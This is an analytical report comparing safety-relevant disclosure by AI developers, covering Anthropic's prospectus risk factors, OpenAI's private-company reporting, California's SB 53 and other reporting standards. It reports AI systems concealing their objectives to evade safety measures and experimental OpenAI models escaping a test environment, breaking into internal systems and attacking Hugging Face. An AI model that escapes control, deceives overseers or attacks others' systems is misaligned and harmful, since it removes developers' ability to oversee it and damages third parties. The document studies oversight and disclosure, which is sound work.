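*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages describe risks. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. It also warned that increasingly autonomous systems could cause large-scale harm without human intervention, because of misalignment or self-preserving behaviour.

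Some of the warnings are about the company's own ability to manage these risks. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, "including our safety research". A misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect misalignment, or introduce weaknesses into the training of later models. Anthropic also disclosed that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that this may reduce its ability to measure their alignment. A developer that loses this ability loses intellectual capital, and it may also lose human capital if its researchers get less practice at work that the models now do.

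Anthropic's warning about insurance best shows the limits of reporting to investors. The company said that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for any single insurer to cover, and possibly for the whole insurance industry. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, and victims bear any damage beyond what the company could pay. Past that point, shareholders lose the same amount from one disaster as from another twice as bad, so financial materiality cannot distinguish between them.

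Nolan also describes a risk that is easier for investors to understand. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company would not open its models to every lawful use, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic has challenged the designation, with mixed results in court so far. It warned investors that the dispute could damage its reputation and lead customers to delay or cancel purchases. This is very close to what the integrated reporting framework asks for, because it shows how standing by a principle lost the company social and relationship capital with the government, which may cost it revenue.

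Figures on money and computing are easy to find. Mowshowitz's ten main takeaways from the filing include $131 billion on hand and commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. Figures for Anthropic's safety spending, safety staff numbers and energy use are not readily available. American rules require a listed company to report its total research spending, and to describe its workforce where that is material, but not to report safety separately. Anthropic could double its research budget while halving the part that goes to safety, and its accounts would show only the overall increase.

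### Is the warning strong enough?

Nolan calls the warnings perhaps the wildest any company has made before going public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the same filing plays down the danger to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. He says Anthropic mentions existential risk briefly and in the passive voice, treats misalignment mostly as an ordinary problem, and understates how much it would give up for safety.

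Nolan and Mowshowitz disagree mainly because they compare the filing with different things. The filing is extraordinary compared with other prospectuses but quite mild compared with what Anthropic's own people say. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. According to the website The State of AI, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, wrote in September that the chance was above 10% within the decade and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. In the passages that Nolan quotes, Anthropic states that a catastrophe is possible but does not give its likelihood.

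Mowshowitz's point about sacrifices is also good, because Amodei was making the opposite case elsewhere. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's October reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin. Amodei listed safety measures that had a commercial cost for Anthropic, including strict biological filters, a delay to the release of Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's own list included the company's decision to drop its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Both lists describe trade-offs between financial capital and safety. An integrated report should set out such trade-offs, but these came out in an argument on social media.

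The State of AI argues that the filing is still a gain. For years, talk of existential risk had few downsides for Anthropic and helped distinguish it from competitors. A prospectus is different because officers and directors sign it and large banks put their names to it. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), published before the filing, treats the possible end of civilisation as such an unusual risk factor that Semafor's business journalists were eager to see how the lawyers would word it.

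A warning in a prospectus is limited evidence of what a company believes, because investors can sue over an omitted risk that later materialises but rarely over a stated risk that does not. A cautious lawyer would therefore mention extinction whether or not the board took it seriously. The signatures would be better evidence of sincerity if Anthropic had made a claim that could turn out to be false, such as a minimum number of days for testing each model.

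A stronger argument for naming the risk comes from mining. Christensen and colleagues found that American mines became safer when their owners had to repeat public safety records in investor filings, so where information appears can matter. Many fund managers who would never open a 186-page risk report will at least have seen coverage of the prospectus. But the mining filings reported inspectors' citations, which investors could compare across companies. Investors can't compare companies using a warning about extinction, and selling their shares would not protect them from extinction.

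### The documents side by side

| | Risk report | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Main readers | The public, safety researchers and staff | People considering buying shares |
| Why Anthropic publishes it | Its own policy | Securities law |
| Who approves it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Officers and directors, who sign it |
| Outside review | METR reviewed the sections on misalignment and automated research | Auditors check the accounts, banks and lawyers check the text, and SEC staff may ask for changes |
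| Frequency | Every three to six months | Once, followed by annual and quarterly reports |

The outside checks on the prospectus are more extensive, but few of them concern safety. The cover carries the standard notice that the SEC has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate. The banks' lawyers can confirm that Anthropic's models write much of its code, but they are unlikely to independently assess whether the models conceal their objectives, which is the kind of question METR's researchers work on.

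Liability is much stricter for the prospectus than for the risk report. Buyers of the shares can sue Anthropic over a material misstatement in the prospectus without proving that anyone meant to deceive them, and the directors and banks can also be liable unless they took reasonable care. A false statement in a risk report would normally have to be deliberate or reckless to count as securities fraud. The Vale case suggests that the SEC would treat a listed company's risk report as a statement to investors. California's law on frontier developers also forbids false statements about catastrophic risk.

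The threat of liability may partly explain why the risk report is more specific than the prospectus. On biological weapons, Anthropic disclosed in the risk report how many exchanges went unfiltered, for how long, and what a later search found. In the prospectus passage that Nolan quotes, it warned only that misuse in biology could cause even greater harm than recent cyberattacks. Anthropic also told investors that its ability to measure alignment "may decline", but they would have to read the risk report and METR's criticism of it to learn how good that ability was.

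Those details are now riskier to publish. Anthropic wrote the August report as a private company, but its next one will reach public shareholders, who may sue if the share price falls after a damaging disclosure. If later risk reports contain fewer admissions like the one about the filters, readers will find it hard to tell whether Anthropic is making fewer mistakes or disclosing fewer of them.

### Who can act on a disclosure

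Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its public shareholders have very little power to enforce that purpose by voting.

Before the listing, Anthropic created a single special share for a company owned by its seven co-founders. The share has no economic value but carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The founders could therefore defeat a proposal that Anthropic publish its spending on safety, even if every other shareholder voted for it. Some large investors would not have a vote, because Anthropic's strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares. The founders' majority also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempt such companies from some requirements for independent directors.

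Shareholders cannot choose most of the board either. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The founders' votes decide the remaining seats. The trustees are therefore better placed than any investor to respond to an alarming risk report. They can ask for an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewer. They had not asked for a review of the August report when it came out.

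The trustees' power is also limited because, as Mowshowitz notes, the founders and employees together can overrule them. He thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety, though Anthropic says AI safety expertise is one of the things it wants in trustees. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, so it should become more important as they leave.

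This arrangement could make Anthropic safer than an ordinary listed company. Gilje and Wittry found that coal mines accepted more low-probability hazards under listed owners, apparently because shareholders pressed managers to keep output up. Anthropic's founders can ignore shareholders who want a model released sooner as well as those who want it delayed, so the outcome depends on the founders' judgement.

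Investors who dislike what they read can sell their shares, or sue if a disclosure was misleading. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, also lets shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance interests if they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price, $2 million would buy about 24,100 shares, which a pension fund could easily afford. The suit would be hard to win, because the directors need only show that their decision was informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not one that every sensible person would reject.

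Delaware also requires a public benefit corporation to send its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, and facts showing how well the company has met them. The framework similarly says that a company with a social purpose should report on it when investors care about it, but Anthropic has a legal duty to report. Its board could measure progress by the number of days spent testing each model or by staff confidence in release decisions. It could also choose vaguer standards, because the law leaves the choice to the board. The law doesn't require anyone outside the company to check the result.

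## OpenAI: disclosure by a developer without public shareholders

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, resembles Anthropic in most ways that affect disclosure. Both train frontier models, are public benefit corporations registered in Delaware, and have their headquarters in California, so the same state AI safety law applies to them. But Anthropic listed in November 2026, while OpenAI has no public shareholders. Comparing the two helps to separate the safety-relevant costs that stay hidden because a developer is private from those that would stay hidden even if it were listed.

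### The draft prospectus

In June 2026 OpenAI sent the SEC a draft prospectus for confidential review. According to its *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), it announced this only because it expected the news to leak, and a listing might be some way off because some of its plans would probably be easier as a private company. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing and said that "given everything happening with safety" it would be a bad time to go public (Estrada, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026). The new target is the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

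SEC staff can read a confidential draft and ask for changes, but the public cannot see it until the company files publicly, which it must do at least 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors. It must release its earlier drafts at the same time. If OpenAI's lawyers tone down a warning about catastrophic risk before the public filing, readers will be able to see the change.

OpenAI can raise a lot of money without listing its shares. It had reportedly raised $11 billion in new funding by early November, according to the headline of Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). EconoTimes reports that it is seeking up to $20 billion, after investors showed less interest than it expected in a plan for $30 billion at a higher valuation. American law generally requires a company to report publicly if it has 2,000 shareholders of record.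 But employees paid in shares mostly do not count towards the limit, and a fund with thousands of clients usually counts as one holder. A company can therefore become one of the most valuable in the world before the public has any right to see its accounts.

### What OpenAI publishes by choice

OpenAI publishes a good deal about its models, including system cards and a Preparedness Framework that sets out how it decides whether a model is safe enough to release. In August it also published an account of a July incident in which experimental models escaped a test environment, broke into some of OpenAI's own systems and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

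OpenAI is more selective about its finances. In September its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Goldman Sachs conference that revenue from businesses had grown by 32% between June and July, while annualised revenue overall had grown by 20%, Estrada reports. Friar chose which figures to give and which month to highlight, and an investor can't do much with a growth rate without knowing the sales it started from or what they cost to earn.

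Some of the missing information has become public through Microsoft, a large listed shareholder. For the quarter to September 2025, Microsoft reported that its investment in OpenAI had reduced its net income by $3.1 billion, which let analysts estimate how much OpenAI was losing. Safety information has not become public this way, because Microsoft's accounts include its share of OpenAI's losses but nothing about OpenAI's testing.

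### What its investors and its foundation can learn

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held a stake worth $135 billion, slightly more than the $130 billion held by the non-profit that controls the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Private investors like Microsoft get the information they have negotiated the right to receive. A large investor can usually get regular financial statements and question the managers, and it could ask about safety too. But it normally has to keep the answers confidential, and it has little reason to spread bad news about a company whose shares it may want to sell.

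A private company that issues more than $10 million of stock to its staff in a year under the usual exemption must give them financial statements and a description of the risks. A safety researcher paid in shares may therefore see accounts that the public cannot.

The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has more power than any investor because it alone appoints the company's directors. Its rights appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed so that the state would not oppose the restructuring. The foundation's safety and security committee can require safeguards or stop a model's release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings and receives the same safety information as the directors. When directors decide a safety question, they may consider only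 OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most human work) benefits all of humanity.

Very little of what the committee learns reaches the public. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, reports that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that it twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and that its requests for more data delayed other models. An integrated report should explain such delays, but these became public only because Elon Musk sued Altman, and the public still lacks details of when and why the committee acted.

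The coalition also doubts that the committee can keep up with the company. The committee's members are part-time directors, and there is no public sign that it has its own staff. Nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. In September 2026, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, to the foundation's board but not the company's. That brought the number of directors who serve only the foundation to two out of 11, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a website that grades the company harshly.

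### What the attorneys general can learn

The attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee the foundation because it is a charity. Under the memorandum, senior executives must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and some of the foundation's directors must be available twice a year. OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations for these meetings. It must also give 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission, a weakening of its power to appoint directors, or a move out of California. Delaware receives advance notice of significant changes in governance, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

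The memorandum does not require any of these notices for a safety incident. OpenAI would have to give California three weeks' notice before moving its headquarters to Texas, but if it lost control of a model in testing, the subject might not come up until the next quarterly meeting.

Paragraph 17 of the memorandum is closer to integrated reporting. It requires OpenAI to publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates progress towards its mission. Delaware law alone requires only a statement to shareholders every two years, so in this respect OpenAI has a stricter public duty than Anthropic. But the board decides what the report covers, as Ebrahim (2026) points out.

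The first report was due around the end of October 2026, and it is unclear whether OpenAI met that date. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to explain when the safety committee had used its powers, how the committee learned of incidents, and what money and staff the committee had, and to include numbers that readers could track over time. A report that answered these questions would cover much of what six-capitals reporting is supposed to disclose about a developer's people and procedures.

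### What a listed company must add

If OpenAI listed in New York, its prospectus would normally need three years of audited accounts. It would then publish audited accounts every year and unaudited ones every quarter, along with its main risks, important lawsuits, and trends that its managers expect to affect results. Its chief executive and finance chief would have to certify these reports. It also could not give important information only to selected investors, so Friar would have to make sure that figures like hers reached the whole market.

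A listed company must promptly report some events on Form 8-K, including a change of control, a new auditor, and the departure of a director, chief executive or finance chief. The list does not include the departure of a head of safety, unless that person is one of the top executives whose pay the company must disclose. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the July attack, according to Not For Private Gain. A listed OpenAI would probably not have had to report this loss of human capital, though outsiders would want to know about it.

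It is less clear whether a listed company would have to disclose the attack itself. Under a rule the SEC adopted in 2023, a listed company must file an 8-K about a cybersecurity incident on its systems if it judges the incident material to investors. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI has said the attack did not affect its customers' data or the availability of its services. A listed company could cite the same facts to argue that investors did not need a filing, but they are much less reassuring to anyone worried about whether OpenAI can contain its models.

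### Fraud rules and private share sales

Private companies may not lie to investors either. The SEC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, covers false or misleading statements made in connection with the sale of any security, listed or not. Section 17(a) of the Securities Act also forbids fraud when a company offers or sells private shares. In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company, with raising more than $700 million by deceiving investors about its technology and finances. A private AI developer that told investors its test environments were secure, knowing they were not, could face similar charges.

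But investors in a private company have a harder time suing. Buyers of Anthropic's shares need not prove intent if the prospectus was misleading, but that rule does not cover private sales. Under Rule 10b-5, an investor in OpenAI would have to prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about it, and that the investor relied on the statement. Shareholders of a listed company often need not prove reliance, because courts presume that the false statement affected the market price. This makes it practical for thousands of small shareholders to sue together. OpenAI's big investors could afford to sue on their own, but they might prefer to settle a dispute quietly and protect the value of their shares.

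These rules forbid lies and half-truths, but none of them requires a private developer to publish anything about safety. Silence is usually legal unless another rule requires disclosure, as one now does for AI developers in California.

### SB 53: who must report, and on what

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies equally to listed and private developers. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take nearly four months to reach that total. Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model has some duties under the law, but most of the demanding ones apply only to large developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded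 $500 million in the previous year.

The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
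- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

This is a form of impact materiality with a very high threshold. If criminals used a model to commit 100,000 separate frauds of $20,000 each, the victims would lose $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold.

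The law also does not count a fall in share value as property damage. A scandal that cut a listed developer's market value by $50 billion without hurting anyone would be highly material under securities law but would not count under SB 53. The two sets of rules therefore complement each other fairly well for very large harms, but both can miss a harm that kills 20 people and barely affects the company's finances.

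| Duty | Who has it | Deadline | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large developers | Review every year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report on each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments | By the time of release | The public |
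| Summary of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | The Office of Emergency Services |
| Warning of imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority |

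The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased model weights and handles incidents. The law does not specify how well the developer must do any of this, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) noted before the final vote. A developer must follow its own framework, but it largely decides what the framework requires. It can publish the transparency report as part of a system card, so the duty may have changed little for a company that already wrote system cards.

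SB 53 is stricter than integrated reporting about leaving out commercially sensitive information. A developer may redact trade secrets and material that could threaten security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

### What SB 53 keeps confidential

The summaries about internal use could be the most informative documents the law requires, because developers use their newest models before release and may never release some of them, such as Anthropic's Model 2. But the public cannot see these summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law. According to the committee, an earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish their assessments of internal models. Legislators dropped that requirement, and another for independent audits from 2030, to satisfy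 the bill's opponents.

Incident reports are confidential too, and the definition of an incident is narrow. It covers theft of model weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model, but each only if it leads to death or injury. It also covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

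An attack like the one on Hugging Face would not fit the first three categories unless somebody was hurt or the damage was enormous. The fourth might apply, depending on whether the models had deceived OpenAI or merely escaped, and on how much the episode showed about future danger. A developer could reasonably argue that it had nothing to report, so the rules could miss warning signs of serious harm.

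Whistleblowers could fill some of these gaps. SB 53 bars developers from punishing an employee who reports a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who complained, and pass complaints to their officers and directors every quarter. An employee who sues over retaliation needs only to show that the report probably contributed to it. The developer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

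SB 53's protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, so a contractor who noticed that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off would not have been protected. This leaves out some of the people closest to the hazard, as does the exemption for contractors' citations in American mining reports.

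A large developer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, less than a millionth of the valuation OpenAI is seeking. An earlier draft of the law set the maximum at $10 million. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

### The law's first year

Outsiders know little about what developers have filed under SB 53. In 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish its first summary of incidents, with developers' names removed, and the attorney general will start reporting on whistleblowers' complaints, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). Until then, the public can't tell how many incidents, if any, developers reported in 2026.

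The first public dispute over compliance came in February, when a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in breach of its own safety commitments. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, as Nolan reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). The attorney general does not seem to have obtained a penalty from any developer under SB 53 yet.

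In May OpenAI published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. In the older document, for example, OpenAI commits to having outsiders evaluate its models and test its safeguards, but in the new one it "may solicit and obtain input". The older document also covers models OpenAI uses internally, while the new one mostly concerns models it releases.

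The coalition opposes OpenAI and may be reading the new document unkindly, but SB 53 does give developers a reason to write two frameworks. OpenAI can face a penalty for breaking the framework it published to comply with the law, but probably not for falling short of more ambitious promises elsewhere. The Vale case raised the same problem for voluntary safety reports. A minimum standard in the law would limit how little a developer could promise in the enforceable framework.

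### The California lawsuit

The most serious legal action so far relies on much older laws. On 16 November California sued OpenAI and its foundation over the July attack and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models in secure environments under constant oversight, when it was breaking its own policies and missing signs that models had escaped.

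The allegation most relevant to disclosure, reported by Xinhua, is that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of AI agents in testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Unlike American mine owners, who can't choose which citations to disclose, OpenAI could decide which incidents to make public. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, and a company could sensibly leave those out. But without a common definition of an incident, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI left out the right ones.

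The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and heavily summarised documents, as Johnson reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court. The memorandum already gave the attorney general the right to quarterly meetings with OpenAI's executives and to timely information about its operations. The attorney general still resorted to subpoenas, so these rights were evidently not enough to get what investigators wanted.

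The state is asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the two defendants would together owe at most $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted one violation for each of a million users whom OpenAI had misled, the maximum would be $5 billion. Consumer law can therefore expose a developer to much larger penalties than SB 53, and the state does not have to show that a catastrophe nearly occurred.

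### Consumer protection in other states and in Washington

Other states are using similar powers. In June a coalition of 42 attorneys general was investigating OpenAI's treatment of user safety, data and children, according to Stan's *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that they aggressively marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks, as Fischer reports in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*.

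The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices whether or not a company is listed. It can also order companies to answer questions even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots and what they did to protect children. The recipients included OpenAI and xAI, both private at the time, and the listed companies Alphabet and Meta.

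That order is a better model for safety reporting than most lawsuits, because the FTC used it to ask competing companies the same kinds of questions at the same time. But the companies answered the FTC rather than the public, and they may mark commercially sensitive material as confidential.

### Zhipu and MiniMax in Hong Kong

Two Chinese developers help test whether a listing would make much difference to safety disclosure. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.AI, and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, well before Anthropic went public in New York. They must publish audited accounts and promptly disclose information that would significantly affect their share prices. Unlike companies listed only in the United States, they must also report on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters every year under the Hong Kong exchange's code.

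The Hong Kong code requires a company to describe how its board oversees ESG matters, how it decided which ones were important, and which parts of the business its report covers. Most of the social disclosures are "comply or explain", so a company may omit one if it gives a reason. Outside assurance is optional. The code's test of materiality is broader than integrated reporting's, because it covers matters that the board considers important enough to investors *and other stakeholders* to be reported. A board could therefore report a serious public hazard without first finding that investors would lose money from it.

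The specific indicators suit manufacturers better than AI developers. Under product responsibility, a company reports the percentage of products sold or shipped that it recalled for safety and health reasons, the number of complaints, and its procedures for quality control and data privacy. Zhipu and MiniMax publish the weights of many of their models, and a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. If such a model later proved dangerous, its developer could still truthfully report a recall rate of zero.

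The code also covers human capital, including staff turnover by gender, age group and region, and average hours of training. If a developer with 1,000 employees lost all ten of its safety researchers, its turnover rate would rise by one percentage point, and the standard breakdown would not show which team had left. A company could add figures for its safety team and publish hazard-test results, but the code requires neither.

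The best available count of Chinese developers' safety disclosures comes from SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm that reviewed 857 models released by nine leading developers, including Zhipu and MiniMax, between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety-test results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results by launch day. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models. For the other 13, the developer had disclosed something about safety, but no result that the researchers could match to the model.

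The 857 releases probably include many small variants, so the developers' main models may have a better record than 3.6%. The companies may also have run tests without publishing the results. Chinese regulators require a security assessment before a company offers many kinds of chatbot to the public, so some testing does take place. Officials receive information that the public does not, as with California's summaries on internal use.

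China Economic Review gives only combined totals, which do not show how Zhipu and MiniMax compare with the rest. The count also cannot show the effect of their listings, since it covers five years when they were private and about eight months when they were listed. It does show that being listed is not enough to ensure disclosure, because Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were listed throughout that period and together published results for at most 31 models.

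### Which gaps a listing would close

Outsiders would learn most about OpenAI's finances from a listing, including whether its revenue covers its costs and how long its cash will last. These facts have some bearing on safety, because a developer that is running out of money has more reason to release a model early. A listing would also give many more people the right to sue if OpenAI misled them. Outsiders would learn far less about the questions that people worried about safety most want answered.

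| What an outsider might ask | OpenAI today | If OpenAI listed in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| How much money is it losing? | Selected figures, plus estimates from Microsoft's accounts | Audited accounts |
| How much does it spend on safety? | No duty to disclose | Total research spending, with no separate figure for safety |
| Have senior safety staff left? | No duty to disclose | No duty, unless they are directors or top executives |
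| How long did it test a model? | Its own choice | Its own choice |
| How risky are the models it uses internally? | Confidential summary to California | The same, plus any risk that is material to investors |
| How often has it lost control of a model in testing? | Report to California if the incident meets SB 53's definition | The same, plus an 8-K if the incident is a material cybersecurity breach |

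The answers would be even weaker if a larger listed company owned the developer, as SpaceX owns xAI. A parent company reports what is material to the whole group, so an incident that would dominate an AI company's annual report might not be important enough to appear in the report of a group that also has a rocket business.

Altman's reluctance to list OpenAI at a dangerous moment therefore keeps less safety information from the public than it might seem. Staying private could even reduce the pressure to take risks, since American coal mines accepted more low-probability hazards under listed owners. California could close more of the remaining gaps than a stock exchange could, by publishing parts of the summaries on internal use and requiring developers to report every loss of control in testing, even if nobody was hurt.

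## Partnership on AI's draft: adding AI to existing reporting standards

Large companies already publish financial and sustainability reports every year, and adding AI to those reports may be easier than creating a separate one for AI. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft of about 20 pages published in July, sets out how a company could do this. Partnership on AI is a non-profit that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies founded in 2016. The draft's announcement, *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI*, gives the share listings of SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic as one reason for the work, because investors are struggling to value such companies.

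The draft is for any company that develops or uses AI, including banks and hospitals, so its questions are general. None of them mentions a model escaping its developer's control or helping someone make a biological weapon. A frontier developer would have to recognise for itself that its "AI-related risks" include these.

### The four parts

The draft separates AI's impacts on people, society and the environment from its risks and opportunities for the company's finances. It covers both in four parts, a structure that several existing standards share.

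| Part | What the company describes | A question for a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | How its board and managers oversee AI | What information about AI does the board receive, and how do staff escalate a problem? |
| Strategy | How AI affects the business, how the business affects other people, and what those people think | What percentage of revenue comes from high-risk uses, such as defence, critical infrastructure and companionship? |
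| Management of impacts, risks and opportunities | How it identifies, ranks and deals with them | What thresholds trigger the board's attention or public disclosure? |
| Metrics and targets | How it measures its performance | What goals has it set for AI incidents? |

The question about thresholds would have been awkward for OpenAI, which California accuses of disclosing only 27 of more than 80 losses of control in testing. To answer it properly, OpenAI would have had to say what rule it used to choose the 27, or that it had no rule. An answer to the revenue question would help Anthropic's shareholders judge how much the company has at stake in its dispute with the American government over military uses.

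Two less prominent prompts come closer to covering safety-relevant costs. The first is about the people, budget and time a company devotes to assessing and managing AI's impacts and risks. A developer that answered it in full would publish the size of its safety team and its safety spending, which US rules for listed companies do not require. The second is about whether executives face penalties for breaching the company's commitments on responsible AI.

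### No standard for AI

A topic standard covers one subject, such as climate change or child labour. Partnership on AI says that none of the three main standard setters has one for AI. The IFRS Foundation's International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) has a general standard, IFRS S1, and a climate standard. It also maintains 77 industry standards, the SASB Standards, which date from 2018 and do not include AI as a topic. The European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS), which EU law requires some large companies to follow, do not cover AI either, nor do the Global Reporting Initiative's standards.

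A company that uses these standards may still have to report on AI. IFRS S1 covers every sustainability-related risk that could reasonably be expected to affect the company's prospects, so a company can report AI as a separate risk or discuss it under another heading. The ESRS require a company to write its own "entity-specific" disclosure when a material topic is missing from the standards. Under GRI rules, a company can treat AI as a material topic and decide what to disclose about it.

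In each case the company chooses what to measure. One developer might count every time a model gets out of a test environment, while another counts only the times a model reaches somebody else's systems. Both could follow the same standard, but nobody could compare their figures. American securities law does not require any of these standards, so Anthropic and SpaceX could ignore them in their US filings.

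### Changes since July

All 12 ISSB members agreed on 22 July to revise the six SASB Standards for technology and communications companies (ISSB, 2026). The staff paper behind the decision, ISSB's *Priorities for the next phase of SASB enhancements* (2026), gives the spread of AI as one of the reasons. The staff had considered addressing a single subject, such as AI, across all 77 industries, but advised against it because informed comments from so many industries would be hard to get. The revision should therefore help with reports by AI developers, but not with reports by the banks and hospitals that use their models. IFRS S1 requires companies to consider the SASB Standards, but not to apply them.

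An AI standard from the ISSB is probably years away. ISCA's *SR News*, a list of developments kept by Singapore's accountancy institute, includes none up to 25 November. On nature, the ISSB took more than three years to go from asking for public comments on its priorities, including nature, in May 2023 to publishing draft guidance in October 2026. It expects to consult on its next set of priorities in 2027. If AI became one of them and work moved at the same speed, a draft would appear in about 2030.

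GRI's *Draft GSSB Work Program 2026-2028* (2026) proposes a new standard on the impacts of digitalisation, including AI and algorithmic decisions. Work on the standard cannot begin until it is fully funded. The programme was on the agenda for approval in June, but it is unclear whether GRI has the money.

The most important change for American developers may come from Europe. EFRAG, the body that drafts the EU's sustainability standards, consulted from July to October on a version for companies based outside the EU. EFRAG's *ESRS for Certain Non-EU Undertakings in Accordance with Article 40a* explains that a company will have to report if its EU turnover exceeds €450 million for two consecutive years and it has an EU branch or subsidiary with turnover above €200 million. This includes unlisted companies, so OpenAI could not avoid reporting by staying private. OpenAI and Anthropic probably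 both sell enough in Europe to have to report.

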